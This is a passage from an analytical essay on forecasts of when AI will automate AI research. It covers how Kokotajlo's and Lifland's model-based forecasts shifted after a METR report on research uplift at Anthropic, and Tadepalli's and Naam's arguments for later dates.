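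The August change was smaller and came mostly from the new methods. Kokotajlo also compared events with *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later data raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, so Kokotajlo made his forecast a month earlier than the model's. Lifland's forecast remained two years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because one of his earlier models had given dates that now looked too early.

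In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. This time they focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they now thought likely to arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 per cent.

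Surprising news has already moved one forecast a long way. Kokotajlo's August model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up in November as large as the 1.7-fold one that METR's report implied. Lifland and colleagues threw out the simulated histories that didn't match that speed-up, and in the rest, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring the histories to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well made the date later, because many of the first set had AI accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

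A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may be wrong, in which case the few of its histories that match events are a poor guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They also used simpler methods, most of which gave dates in the second half of 2027. Extending the staff's own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028.

The group did not cite continual learning as a reason for any of these changes, and the August description of the model has no separate input for it. A breakthrough would have to enter indirectly, perhaps through faster growth in uplift or better research taste. The model assumes that developers' supply of useful training data improves in step with their algorithms. Lifland corrects for this by hand because he thinks a shortage of data could make progress slower than the model predicts. Agents that learned from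 their work might ease that problem, since they would be a new source of data.

The model doesn't include continual learning explicitly, but it partly accounts for it by extending past trends. Those trends include the effects of earlier inventions, such as reasoning models, so extending them assumes that researchers will keep making advances of about that size. A forecaster who added further progress for continual learning would count some of the same progress twice, unless she expected it to be a bigger advance than usual.

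In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that most of the ways he could see for AI research to be fully automated before 2028 involved a large advance that broke the existing trend. Forecasts have since moved to 2027, though no such advance has been made public. Anthropic may have made one without disclosing it, but METR attributed the speed-up mainly to AI's help with research.

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts had short timelines in early 2025, grew more sceptical later that year, and returned to short ones in early 2026. Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved from early 2028 to late 2029 and then back to 2027 in less than a year and a half. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with events and finds that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had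 expected slower progress than there was. By March, Cotra had to acknowledge that her January forecasts had also underestimated progress. People may have reacted too strongly to each disappointing or exciting release and still underestimated the trend.

### The case for later dates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but he changed his mind about what followed from them. His main objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) is that faster AI research is evidence about whether AI could automate AI research, but not about whether it would soon match top experts at everything else. METR's report has no bearing on the second question. People with long timelines often accept that AI could automate AI research but doubt that it would soon match experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that nobody has collected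 or on tasks where success is hard to judge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report raises two people's estimates of the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 from 20 to 70 per cent. One thinks there would then be an 80 per cent chance of reaching Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the same date, so her forecast for that milestone rises from 16 to 56 per cent. The other puts that chance at only 10 per cent, so his forecast rises from 2 to 7 per cent, even though he believes the report as fully as she does. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

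Tadepalli also thinks AI contributes less to the speed-up than the group assumes. Besides the growth in experimental computing power, he considers what large estimates of uplift would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, that speed would be equivalent under Greenblatt's formula to 10.8 times the computing power (7^(0.55/0.45)). Anthropic should then be willing to lose 91 per cent of its experimental computing rather than give up its best models. By a similar calculation, it should be willing to lose 98 per cent of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that many people at the company would agree to either trade.

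OpenAI asked its own researchers this sort of question. The median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its people, to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. But the researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so their answers measure only the gain since then. The full speed-up from AI must be larger, though it would have to be much larger to reach seven.

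Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recent success. Its public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI's help with research were now decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli admits that the gap between the companies' internal models may be wider than the gap between their public models.

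Naam has a more basic complaint about forecasts built on time horizons. At 80 per cent success, the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those he calculated from real work at OpenAI and Google. The objection about impossible tasks applies here too. Naam's complaint is weaker against the August model, which gives most weight to uplift, though estimates of uplift depend heavily on self-reports by staff.

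None of these objections supports a particular late date, and Erdil's 30 years was a judgement from early 2025, before most of the progress described here. The objections do suggest that continual learning could matter most if the obstacle after automated AI research is a lack of data and experience in other fields, because agents that learned while working in those fields would address that lack directly. In the invented example, a breakthrough that raised the chance of the remaining step from 10 to 40 per cent would raise the sceptic's forecast from 7 to 28 per cent. The forecast of someone who already gave that step an 80 per cent chance could rise by at most 14 points.
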